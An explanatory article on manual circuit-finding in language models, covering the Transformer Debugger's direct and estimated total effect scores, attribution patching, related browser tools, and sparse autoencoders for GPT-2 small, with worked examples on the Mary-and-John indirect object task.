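# Finding circuits in language models by hand with no-code tools

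## What the tools show and the ideas they rest on

Circuit-finding tools let a researcher look inside a language model while it makes a single prediction. The researcher uses them to answer one kind of question: why did the model output token A and not token B for a given prompt? (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which language models take in and produce text.) The tool first lists the internal parts of the model that pushed the output towards A or towards B. The researcher can then open each part, see what else makes it respond, and switch it off to see how the output changes. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers in the field mostly work in code, and the tools let them do the same steps by clicking buttons in a browser.

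An early example is the Transformer Debugger, a tool for investigating small language models. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was then working on how to control AI systems more capable than people, announced it on 12 March 2024 in *Transformer Debugger* (2024). Its demonstration videos use GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI published in 2019. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, called the tool "a quick and easy way to discover circuits manually", as quoted in InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases Transformer Debugger tool*. The process is manual because the software only ranks and displays the parts, and a person decides which of them belong together in an explanation and what each one does.

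### One sentence and two names

GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", as almost any reader would. Researchers call this task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behavior to 26 internal parts of the model, and the Transformer Debugger's videos use the same task. The task suits this sort of work because a simple rule gives the right answer (pick the name that appears only once) and there is one obvious wrong answer to compare it with.

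The model's raw output is a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary (50,257 tokens for GPT-2). A standard formula, the softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for the Python interpretability library TransformerLens, prints the scores for a near-identical sentence about a bottle of milk. "Mary" gets a logit of 18.09 and a probability of about 70%. "John" gets 15.35 and 4.5%, ranking just behind "the" and just ahead of "them".

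Explaining why the model prefers Mary to John means explaining the logit difference, which is the score of the token under study (the target) minus the score of a chosen rival (the distractor). Here it is 18.09 − 15.35 = 2.74. Each unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so Mary is about fifteen times as likely as John, which agrees with the two probabilities.

There are two reasons to use the difference rather than Mary's logit alone. First, adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little, but subtracting one logit from another cancels the constant. Second, the difference isolates the choice between the names. Much of the model's computation on this sentence goes into determining that a person should come next, and anything that raises "Mary" and "John" equally cancels too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) call explanations of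 this form contrastive in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The drawback is that the answer depends on which word "Mary" is compared with, so a researcher who uses "the" instead of "John" should expect a different list of parts.

A single sentence can also mislead. GPT-2 small favours "John" by about one logit, whatever the sentence. TransformerLens removes this bias by running every sentence twice, once with each name as the right answer. Over eight prompts the logit difference averages 3.55, but it ranges from 1.72 to 5.77. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. The model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%.

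### The output as a sum

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It processes text in 12 layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector of 768 numbers, which starts by encoding just the token and its place in the text. Every layer contains an attention part followed by a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Each part reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and is the only way the layers exchange information.

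Because every part adds its output, the vector at the end is a plain sum. At the last token position,

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{12} a_{\ell,j} + m_\ell\Big)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector, $a_{\ell,j}$ is what attention head $j$ in layer $\ell$ wrote, and $m_\ell$ is what that layer's MLP wrote. To get the logit of a token, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed vector belonging to that token (a dot product). Write $u$ for Mary's fixed vector minus John's. Then

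$$\text{logit difference} = u\cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell,j} u\cdot a_{\ell,j} + \sum_{\ell} u\cdot m_\ell$$

That is 157 terms for GPT-2 small: one for the starting vector, 144 for the heads and 12 for the MLPs. Each term is the direct effect of one part, which is what its own write adds to the logit difference, excluding any effect that write has through later parts. Before computing the logits, the model rescales the final vector (layer normalisation) by an amount that depends on everything in the vector, so the usual fix is to hold the scale at the value it had in that run. With the scale fixed and the names balanced as above, TransformerLens recovers the model's average logit difference of 3.552 to three decimals.

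An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to that token and the ones before it (its attention pattern), takes a weighted mix of the information at those positions, and adds a transformed version to the current position's residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head calculates which positions to attend to separately from what to copy from them. Only attention heads can carry information about "Mary", the second word, to the final "to", where the model has to produce the answer.

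An MLP processes each position separately. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. Each neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with its input vector and applies a nonlinear function to get its activation. It then multiplies its fixed output vector by that activation and adds the result to the residual stream. So each $m_\ell$ term splits further into contributions from individual neurons, and each neuron has a direct effect too.

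### Too many parts to read

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 neurons, and its attention heads bring the total to 37,008 components. A component is a part of the model that a tool lists separately. Because the same neuron can be active at "store" and inactive at "gave", researchers examine nodes, each of which is one component at one token position in one run. The sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, which makes more than half a million nodes. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, with about 124 million parameters by the count in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025). Gemma-2-2B, still a small model, has 239,616 MLP neurons, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Nobody can read through that many nodes, so a tool has to begin by ranking them by some estimate of how much each contributed, and the researcher works down from the top.

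The aim of working down the list is to assemble a circuit. Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph, with the terms of its computation (in their case, attention heads) as nodes and the interactions between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Chris Olah and colleagues started this line of research on image networks with the essay *Zoom In* (2020), where the nodes were features, meaningful directions in the space of activations. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Elhage framework, concedes in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that "circuit" is a fuzzy term. Most of the ambiguity is in what it means for a subgraph to be "responsible for" a behaviour.

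The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes circuits that recover performance on a whole dataset from circuits that account for the model's decision on one input. Wang and colleagues found a circuit for a dataset. A researcher who types one sentence into a browser tool gets, at best, a circuit for that sentence, and would need to check separately whether the same nodes produce the behaviour in a sentence about Tom and James at the park.

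### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A ranked list helps only if the researcher can tell what the items on it do. For a neuron, the natural method is to collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they share, but often they share nothing. The introductory site AISafety.info gives an example from an image network, a neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Barez and colleagues use the term only if the neuron responds strongly to two distinct concepts and changing its activation alters the model's behaviour in connection with both. If a polysemantic neuron is near the top of the list for the Mary sentence, its activation alone does not show which concept it was responding to.

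The usual explanation is superposition. A layer with 3,072 neurons has too few to dedicate one to each of the tens of thousands of properties of text that might be worth tracking. On this account, the model spreads each property over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many properties. Researchers therefore began looking for directions in activation space instead of single neurons. Their main tool became the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of many. The Transformer Debugger lists such features alongside neurons and heads.

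Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, as Barez and colleagues point out, but researchers routinely observe polysemantic neurons. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that rotating perpendicular feature directions is enough to make neurons polysemantic without any crowding, and that polysemantic units also appear in models with spare capacity. The cause matters less to someone using a tool, because single neurons are the wrong thing to label under either explanation.

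*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) raises a more practical challenge by showing that a circuit made of neurons can be small enough to be useful, which many researchers had doubted. In a test of subject–verb agreement ("the parents are", "the parent is") in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 MLP neurons reproduced the model's preference for the right verb form almost perfectly, with the other MLP neurons held at their average values. That is roughly as compact as a circuit of sparse features. Neuron circuits had seemed larger partly because earlier comparisons used the MLP's output vector, which needs circuits about 100 times larger than the neurons' own activations do. Size is therefore no longer much of a reason to reject neurons, but legibility may still be one, because a short list of neurons that each respond to several unrelated things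 is hard to describe. However, the team also found small groups of neurons with a recognisable function, such as getting from a city to its state.

### Reading an activation and changing it

Users of these tools can easily confuse two different kinds of evidence, one from reading a run and the other from intervening in it. Reading means recording numbers during an ordinary run, such as a neuron's activation or a head's attention pattern. Direct effects also count as reading, since they are calculated from a run that has already finished. Intervening means changing the run. In Nanda's description, the researcher stops the network once it has computed an activation, replaces the value and lets the rest of the computation continue. Ablation, which the tools offer as a way to switch off a component, is an intervention in which the new value is meant to remove the component's contribution.

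It is easy to read too much into what the tools show. According to TransformerLens, when a head attends to a word, this shows only that the head moves information from that word's position. The information may not be about the word itself. By the later layers, for example, the position of a full stop may hold a summary of the whole sentence.

In the Mary task, copying activations between prompts reveals essential work in the early layers that reading the output misses, because the work happens at an earlier position. In the TransformerLens notebook, the logit difference at the final "to" shows essentially no preference for the right name until layer 7 (the layers run from 0 to 11). The next experiment uses prompts in which the other name repeats, which flips the preferred answer and makes the logit difference −3.55. The residual stream from the original prompts is then copied into these prompts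 at one position and one layer at a time. In the early layers, copying it at the second mention of the repeated name restores nearly all of the original preference. The decisive information moves to the last position only around layers 7 and 8.

### No code to explore, some code to install

Users can explore a model with the Transformer Debugger without writing code, but they need the command line to set it up. According to the copy of its instructions on the software index Ecosyste.ms, the user has to install Python and Node.js, download the repository and install two packages from the command line. The user then has to run a server for the model alongside a viewer that shows the results in the browser. The index's record from spring 2025 lists no changes to the code after June 2024, so a newcomer today may well need to make some repairs first.

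Later tools run on someone else's computer, so the user needs only a web page. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced an open-source release for attribution graphs, diagrams that link a model's features for one prompt, with an interface hosted by the interpretability platform Neuronpedia. With a library like TransformerLens, every step takes a few lines of Python, but the researcher can measure whatever seems worth measuring. The hosted route is far easier, but it covers only models for which somebody has already trained the sparse networks that supply the features.

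## How the Transformer Debugger ranks the parts behind a prediction

A user of the Transformer Debugger enters a prompt, a target and a distractor. For example, the prompt could be the sentence about Mary and John up to the final "to", with "Mary" as the target and "John" as the distractor. The software runs GPT-2 small on the prompt and returns a table of nodes, with scores for how much each one raised or lowered the logit difference between the target and the distractor. This sentence produces more than half a million nodes, and a user might open a few dozen, so the scores largely determine which parts of the model the user sees.

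### From a prompt to a table

The browser app, the neuron viewer, sends the prompt to the activation server, which runs GPT-2 small forward to get the activations and logits. The server then works backwards from the logit difference to find how sensitive that difference is to each activation. Developers use the same backward pass to train neural networks, but here the model doesn't change. The server calculates the scores from the activations and sensitivities, then sends the scores to the browser.

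A component's score covers one run and doesn't show what the component does on other text. To help with that, the viewer has pages for individual neurons, attention heads and sparse features. These pages draw on the passages that activate each component most strongly, which OpenAI collected in advance, and on labels written by another language model. According to the repository's *Activation Server* page, the server can read these stored files from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The model runs on the user's own machine, but the pages would lose most of their content if OpenAI took the files down.

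The table lists neurons and attention heads by default. Whoever starts the server can also load autoencoders, which adds one or two buttons in the browser. "Use MLP autoencoder" replaces the neurons in the table with sparse features, and "Use Attention autoencoder" does the same for the heads. The autoencoders in the repository's example commands take as input what an MLP or attention layer adds to the residual stream. Each of their features therefore has an output vector, as a neuron does, so the same formulas can score both.

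An attention head at the final "to" may draw on several earlier words at once, so OpenAI's code can treat a head at one pair of positions, the one it writes to and the one it attends to, as a node. The head at "to" then gets one score for what it moved from "Mary" and another for what it moved from "store". A 14-token sentence has 105 such pairs, so the 144 heads alone make 15,120 nodes.

The user starts the server with a command that names the model. The command must also name the autoencoders for the buttons to appear. By default the server accepts requests only from a browser on the same machine, so a team must edit the server's configuration to share one copy. Generating new labels also requires access to OpenAI's paid API.

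Changes to the *Transformer Debugger*'s public code stopped in June 2024, less than three months after its release, though more than 4,000 GitHub users had starred the repository by spring 2025. Parts of the code still read like a research team's working notes. For example, the file *reconstituter_class.py* opens with a comment from "Dan" (presumably Dan Mossing, the first-listed contributor) that it "may have some names or details wrong".

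### Direct effect

The direct effect, which counts only a node's own write, is the simpler of the two main scores. To calculate it, the server needs to know which direction in the residual stream favours Mary over John. The file *direct_effects.py* in OpenAI's repository gets the direction from a gradient, which is a list of 768 numbers, one for each entry of the residual stream. Each number gives the rate at which the logit difference changes as that entry changes. The code takes the gradient at the very end of the model, just before the final layer normalisation. With $D$ for the logit difference, $a_i$ for the activation of node $i$ and $w_i$ for its output vector,

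$$\text{direct effect}_i = a_i\,(w_i\cdot g), \qquad g=\frac{\partial D}{\partial h_{\text{final}}}$$

Without the normalisation, $g$ would simply be $u$, Mary's fixed vector minus John's. The normalisation subtracts the average of the 768 entries, divides by a scale $s$ and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Call the list of weights $\gamma$. If $s$ stays at the value it had in the run, then

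$$g=\frac{1}{s}\big(v-\bar v\big), \qquad v=\gamma\odot u$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry and $\bar v$ is the average entry of $v$, subtracted from each of them.

The scores make little sense as a breakdown of the logit difference unless $s$ is held fixed. Doubling the whole final vector would also double $s$, leaving the logits almost exactly the same. A gradient that takes changes in $s$ into account must therefore be zero along the direction of the final vector, so the direct effects of everything the model wrote would add up to zero. With $s$ fixed, they add up to the logit difference, apart from a constant that the normalisation contributes. OpenAI's code includes an option to hold the scale fixed in several of its calculations.

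The main weakness of direct effects is that they omit a node's influence through later nodes. The model computes its next-word scores from the final vector at the last position only. A neuron at any of the other 13 positions, such as "store" or the second "John", writes to its own position, so its direct effect on the answer is exactly zero, however much the answer depends on it. Early nodes at the last position can also score close to zero if they work mainly by changing what later nodes do.

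The same method can explain behavior inside the model, such as why a given head attends to a given word, which OpenAI lists among the questions the tool can address. The server starts its backward pass from the head's attention score instead of the logits, and takes the gradient at the residual stream just before that head. Every earlier node then gets a value for its direct effect on the attention score. Later nodes get zero because they cannot have influenced it.

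### Estimated total effect

The estimated total effect is meant to count every route from a node to the output, including routes through later parts. The formula is short:

$$\text{estimated total effect}_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial a_i}$$

The gradient here is with respect to the node's own activation, so it includes the node's effects through later heads and MLPs. In *edge_attribution.py*, OpenAI calls this product of activation and gradient the node's attribution.

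The estimated total effect can be read as a prediction of what would happen if someone switched the node off, with the sign reversed. Suppose the activation drops from $a$ to zero. If the logit difference responded linearly, it would change by $(0-a)$ times the gradient, or $-a\,\partial D/\partial a$. The estimated total effect is $a\,\partial D/\partial a$. A reader asked about the sign in the comments on *Attribution Patching: Activation Patching at Industrial Scale*, a post about this family of methods. The author agreed with the calculation and explained that the sign is flipped by convention, so that a component that helps gets a positive value and one that does damage gets a negative value.

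Attribution patching, the more general method, predicts what would happen if an activation from another prompt replaced the original. If $a'$ is the activation on the other prompt, the predicted change is

$$\Delta D\approx (a'-a)\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial a}$$

The Transformer Debugger's score corresponds to setting $a'$ to zero, so the user needs to supply only one prompt. However, zero may be an unusual value for a component that is always somewhat active.

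The debugger estimates each node's total effect because this is much faster than measuring it. Switching off half a million nodes one at a time to measure their effects would take half a million runs of the model. One forward pass and one backward pass give the activation and gradient for every node, and the estimates are then calculated by multiplication.

### Three nodes and two rankings

An invented model with three active nodes shows how the scores can differ. An early head at the last position carries the information that John has already appeared twice. A relay neuron in a later layer responds to that information and raises Mary's score. A side neuron, also in a later layer, raises Mary's score for an unrelated reason.

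The early head has an activation of 2, the relay neuron 3 and the side neuron 1.5. The relay neuron's activation depends on the early head's by the rule

$$a_{\text{relay}}=\max(0,\;2a_{\text{early}}-1)$$

which gives the 3. The third column below is $w_i\cdot g$, the effect of one unit of activation through the node's own write. The last column is the drop in the logit difference if someone sets the node to zero and reruns this little model.

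| Node | Activation | Direct effect per unit | Direct effect | Gradient | Estimated total effect | Measured drop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Early head | 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Relay neuron | 3 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Side neuron | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The direct effects add up to the logit difference, 4.0. The relay neuron has the largest direct effect, and the early head ranks last, with a small effect in favour of John. The estimated total effect ranks the early head first. Each extra unit of its activation directly lowers the logit difference by 0.1 but adds 2 units to the relay neuron, for a net gain of 1.9.

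The estimated total effects add up to 8.0, twice the logit difference, because most of the early head's effect passes through the relay neuron and is counted for both nodes. An estimated total effect therefore can't be read as a percentage of the logit difference.

The two late neurons have no gap between their scores, because no later component uses their output. The early head has a gap of 4.0, which suggests that almost all of its useful effect comes through other components. A researcher who sees a gap that large would want to identify those components.

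The Transformer Debugger can help here because it also scores connections, or edges, between nodes. To score the edge from node $i$ to a later node $j$, the code multiplies three things: the sensitivity of the logit difference to node $j$, the sensitivity of node $j$ to the residual stream just before it, and what node $i$ wrote there:

$$\text{edge}_{i\to j}=\frac{\partial D}{\partial a_j}\left(\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial h}\cdot a_i w_i\right)$$

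For the early head and the relay neuron, this comes to 1.0 × 2 × 2 = 4.0, which accounts for the whole gap. If the later node is an attention head, the code calculates separate scores for its query, key and value. The query and key determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. An earlier node may therefore have changed where the head attends without supplying any of the content the head copied.

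There are far more edges than nodes, so the tool needs an efficient way to score them. A single gradient at a chosen node gives the strength of its connections from all earlier nodes. To find which later nodes the chosen node fed, the code uses a Jacobian–vector product, a related calculation that runs forwards through the model.

### Why the estimate can be wrong

In the example, the estimated total effect of the early head is 3.8, but the actual effect of switching it off is only 2.8. The estimate is too high because the relay neuron's activation, which falls by 2 for every unit taken from the early head, stops falling at zero. The gradient measures only the slope at the current activation, so it doesn't account for this limit.

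An error of that size would put the wrong node at the top of the table but would hardly hide an important one. Attention can produce errors large enough to hide one. A head converts its scores for the available positions into weights with a softmax, which flattens out as the weights approach 0 or 1. Suppose a head divides its attention between two words, and a single earlier node is responsible for a 6-point lead that gives "Mary" 99.75% of the weight. At this point on the curve, one point of lead changes the weight by only about 0.0025, so the gradient estimate for losing all 6 points is a drop of 0.015. Without the node, the two scores would be level and the weight on "Mary" would fall to 50%, a drop of nearly 0.5. The estimate is too small by a factor of more than 30, so a node on which the head's attention depends could end up far down the list.

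The software can correct this error with fairly little compute by recomputing the attention weights exactly for the changed query or key and using the gradient only for the steps that follow.

Cancellation is harder to spot. Suppose a node directly raises the logit difference by 2.00 but lowers it by 1.90 through a later node that counteracts it. The true total is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by just 10%, the estimate becomes −0.09, and the node appears to promote John when it slightly promotes Mary. Comparing the two scores gives some protection, because a direct effect of 2.00 with a total near zero suggests that later nodes are counteracting the first.

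A node with an activation of zero gets zero on both scores, whatever its gradient. The rankings therefore miss nodes that affect a behaviour by not firing. For example, if a neuron that usually suppresses repeated names stays inactive on a sentence, it will not be near the top of either ranking, though comparing the sentence with a second prompt might reveal it.

The scores are still useful. Switching off the top 50 nodes one at a time takes only 50 runs, which require little compute on a model the size of GPT-2 small, and it catches overestimates. Underestimates are a more serious problem because users won't think to test a node that never appeared near the top. It is sensible to sort by both scores and to be suspicious of an explanation in which some step seems to happen without any node performing it.

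### Contributions that mean nothing

Even a perfectly accurate score can mislead, because a real contribution can be incidental. GPT-2 small has many more neurons than the 768 dimensions of its residual stream, so the neurons' output vectors cannot all be perpendicular. If a neuron has nothing to do with names, its output vector will usually still point slightly towards Mary or John by chance.

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 3.6%. Imagine 1,000 active neurons at the last position that have no connection with names, each of which would move the logit difference by 0.5 if it pointed straight along the Mary-minus-John direction. Chance overlap gives each of them about 0.018, up or down. Since most of this cancels, the typical total is around 0.6, and the largest single contribution is likely to be around 0.06. (Real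 output vectors are not random, so the true numbers could be quite different.)

Because the average logit difference is about 3.6, random noise of 0.6 in either direction would seldom change which name gets the higher logit. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to remove this noise. The ranked table doesn't distinguish it from useful contributions, so below the few strong nodes the researcher finds a long stretch of small scores that mixes the two.

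Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) studies the same problem in the model's weights, the fixed numbers that connect its units. Weights are appealing to read because they give the direct effect of one unit on another in every context, whereas a Transformer Debugger score applies to one prompt. But some weights are interference caused by superposition. They exist because features have to share space, and they serve no purpose in the computation. Reading only the large weights does not solve this in the tiny model, because helpful and harmful weights occur at every magnitude.

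If the same is true of larger models, then neither choosing a cut-off on the Transformer Debugger's table nor switching nodes off will separate the circuit from the noise. Removing a node that pushes towards Mary by accident still lowers the logit difference by the amount shown in the table. Changing the names should help. A neuron that happens to overlap with the Mary-minus-John direction has no reason to overlap with Tom-minus-James, whereas a head that copies whichever name appears once should score highly on both. The tool scores one prompt at a time, so the user has to make this comparison by hand.

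### Two other ways to choose

The Transformer Debugger's scores depend on which two words it compares. Other browser tools select parts without comparing two words, and they highlight different parts.

Two years earlier, *LM-Debugger* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) presented a tool that focuses on the MLP layers. The tool treats an MLP layer's output as a sum of small updates, one for each neuron. To translate an update into vocabulary, it multiplies the neuron's output vector by the fixed vector of every token and lists the tokens with the highest scores. If the top tokens were "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Friday", a user would reasonably conclude that the neuron promotes days of the week. The user can then turn the update up or down and see how the model's prediction changes, so the tool can be used to steer a model as well as inspect it.

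LM-Debugger shows the largest updates, measuring size as the activation multiplied by the length of the output vector. For the sentence about Mary and John, a neuron that strongly promotes all first names would probably rank high. The same neuron would have almost no direct effect in the Transformer Debugger, because it raises both names equally and the subtraction cancels its contribution. LM-Debugger's ranking is more useful for finding out why the model expects a name at all. It leaves a serious gap in explaining why the name is Mary, because the tool's updates come from the MLPs and only attention heads can carry "Mary" to the last position.

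The translation into vocabulary has stayed in use longer than the tool's way of choosing updates. OpenAI's code can apply it to any node in the Transformer Debugger, including attention heads. The code first subtracts the average score over all tokens, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The translation works best in the late layers, because an early neuron's output is mainly used by other components, and the tokens nearest to its output vector may reveal very little about what it does.

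Meta's LM Transparency Tool, released in 2024, covers heads and MLPs together in one diagram. It starts from the vector at the top of the model, at the position where the model makes the prediction, and works down. At each step it estimates how much of the resulting vector each incoming contribution accounts for. It keeps the contributions above a threshold and repeats the process for whatever fed them. The finished diagram shows the main routes that information took from the prompt to the output. The user can open a block to see which heads or neurons were responsible for a change, and read their output as vocabulary.

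The LM Transparency Tool's developers report that finding routes this way is about a hundred times faster than patching, which has to rerun the model for each part it tests. The comparison is fair, but the Transformer Debugger also avoids those reruns by using a single backward pass. More importantly, the two tools measure different things. The LM Transparency Tool needs no distractor, so it can trace a prediction that has no obvious rival, and it shows how information reached the last position before the user knows which nodes to examine. But a contribution can make up a large part of a vector without favouring one name over the other. In the Mary sentence, the diagram should include the parts that establish that a person's name comes next, with no direct way to distinguish them from the parts that favour Mary.

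## Sparse features in place of neurons

The Transformer Debugger can list sparse features in place of neurons or attention heads. Each feature is meant to respond to one recognisable thing, which many neurons do not. The features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which researchers train on the language model's activations. Using features changes which parts a user can read, score and switch off, but leaves the language model itself unchanged. An explanation made of features can therefore be no better than the autoencoder that produced them.

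### Splitting an activation into features

An SAE takes a vector $x$ of activations from one place in the model, such as the 768 numbers that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. Its encoder turns $x$ into a list $f$ of feature activations, and its decoder turns that list into an approximation of $x$, written $\hat{x}$. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form:

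$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and the constant vectors $b$. The function $\sigma$ turns negative values into zeros, which leaves most features inactive. Each feature $i$ has a decoder vector $d_i$, which is its column of the decoder matrix. The reconstruction is the sum of the active features' decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant vector. The full set of features is called the dictionary, and it usually has many more entries than $x$ has numbers.

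Training looks for values that make a loss small. In the most common early version, the loss is

$$L=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activation, which pushes the network to use few features at a time, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The decoder vectors must have length 1, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors.

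The penalty also makes activations slightly too small. If a single feature fits $x$ perfectly at an activation of 2, the loss is lowest at $2-\lambda/2$. Many newer SAEs avoid this with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty.

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Take three features whose decoder vectors point 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1=(1,\,0),\quad d_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\quad d_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

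Suppose the encoder uses the same three vectors, with no constants, and the model's activation is $x=(2,\,0.3)$. The dot products with the three vectors are 2, −0.74 and −1.26. The encoder sets the negative ones to zero, so $f=(2,0,0)$ and the reconstruction is $(2,0)$. The SAE represents the activation as feature 1 at strength 2, and the reconstruction omits the 0.3. With $\lambda=0.1$, the loss is 0.09 + 0.2 = 0.29.

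Three features fit into two dimensions here only because one is active at a time. If features 1 and 2 were both present at strength 1, $x$ would be $(0.5,\,0.87)$. This encoder would give each an activation of 0.5, and the reconstruction would be half the right size. SAEs rely on the model using few of its features at once, and this assumption might be wrong in places.

### Switching off a feature

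The leftover part of the activation, $\varepsilon=x-\hat{x}$, is the reconstruction error. A tool can't simply throw it away. If the later layers received $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, the model's output would change before the user had switched anything off. The usual solution is to keep the error as one more term in the sum:

$$x=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i f_i\,d_i+\varepsilon$$

With nothing ablated, this is exactly the original activation, so the model computes its original output. To ablate feature $i$, the tool subtracts $f_i d_i$, leaves $\varepsilon$ unchanged and runs the rest of the model. In the example, ablating feature 1 turns $(2,\,0.3)$ into $(0,\,0.3)$. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes the same procedure for a chat interface released in September 2024. Users could turn features of Llama 3 8B up or down, and the part of the activation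 that the SAE failed to capture stayed the same.

The debugger scores features as it scores neurons, with the decoder vector as the output vector. The SAE's error also contributes to the logit difference, and this contribution can be large even when the error is small. Suppose the direction that favours Mary over John is $g=(0.5,\,1)$. Feature 1 then has a direct effect of 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, and the error has a direct effect of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The error makes up about 2% of the squared length of $x$ but accounts for 23% of the total direct effect favouring Mary. This can happen because the training loss measures how much of $x$ the SAE reconstructs, not which parts of $x$ the model uses to choose between two names.

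### The autoencoders for GPT-2 small

The main instructions for the *Transformer Debugger* don't give the sizes of its dictionaries, but a separate OpenAI release, *Sparse autoencoder for GPT2 small*, gives an idea of the scale. It has an autoencoder with 32,768 features for each of the 12 MLP layers, trained on about 64 million tokens with the penalty described above. The total of 393,216 features is more than ten times the number of MLP neurons, although only a small fraction should be active on any one token.

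OpenAI trained two versions. One rebuilds the 3,072 neuron activations inside the layer, so each of its features is a combination of neurons. The other rebuilds the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. The debugger's example commands use the second version, whose drawback is that the user no longer sees which neurons contributed.

In June 2024, three months after announcing the debugger, OpenAI released more autoencoders for GPT-2 small. Some of these have 131,072 features per layer, according to Neuronpedia, where users can browse them. The same feature number refers to different features in the new and older sets, so users should check which set a number comes from before looking up its label.

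In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE for each of GPT-2 small's attention layers. Depending on the layer, an average of 3 to 21 features were active per token. The group inspected 30 random features per layer and could interpret about 80% of them. They also estimated that at least 90% of the model's 144 heads have several unrelated roles, so heads, like neurons, seem to need splitting up.

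Kissane and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the outputs of a layer's 12 heads, placed end to end before the layer combined them. Each decoder vector therefore has one slice per head, and the slice's length shows roughly how much that head contributes to the feature. An autoencoder trained on the layer's combined output, like the one in the debugger's example commands, has no separate slices for the heads. Switching the table from heads to features may make it clearer what the layer wrote but harder to tell which head wrote it.

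### What the reconstruction leaves out

To find out how much an SAE misses, researchers usually put $\hat{x}$ into the model without the error and measure how much worse it becomes at predicting text. They report the result as "loss recovered". A score of 100% means that the model predicts as well as before, and 0% means that it does as badly as when zeros replace the activation. Leask and colleagues measured this for eight SAEs trained on the residual stream at one layer of GPT-2 small. Five of them show the pattern:

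| Features in the dictionary | Active per token | Mean squared error | Loss recovered |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

A dictionary 128 times as large cuts the squared error by only 58%, and the last doubling cuts it by 6%. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggests that still larger dictionaries won't eliminate the error, because the curve that best fits it as SAEs grow levels off above zero. A linear formula can also predict part of the error from the model's activation, so the error isn't just random noise.

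An SAE that scores 98% can still noticeably reduce the language model's quality, because the score is measured against zeroing the whole residual stream at one layer, which wrecks the model. If the normal loss is 3 and zeroing raises it to 11, recovering 98% of the difference still leaves the loss at 3.16. The score is also an average over ordinary text, so an SAE could score well and still miss most of what matters for one sentence about Mary and John.

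Carrying the error along keeps the model's output correct but doesn't make the explanation complete. A sensible precaution is to score the error as a node alongside the features, as Arora and colleagues did when they tested circuits made of SAE features. If the error ranks near the top, the features have missed something important. But the error has no label or list of top-activating texts, so the researcher learns very little about what they missed.

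### Features that depend on the dictionary

If SAEs found the model's true building blocks, a larger SAE would contain every feature in a smaller one, plus extras. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving features between SAEs of different sizes. They compared the features' decoder vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half the size.

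Adding such a feature to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstructions, so it had been missing something. One new feature responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one.

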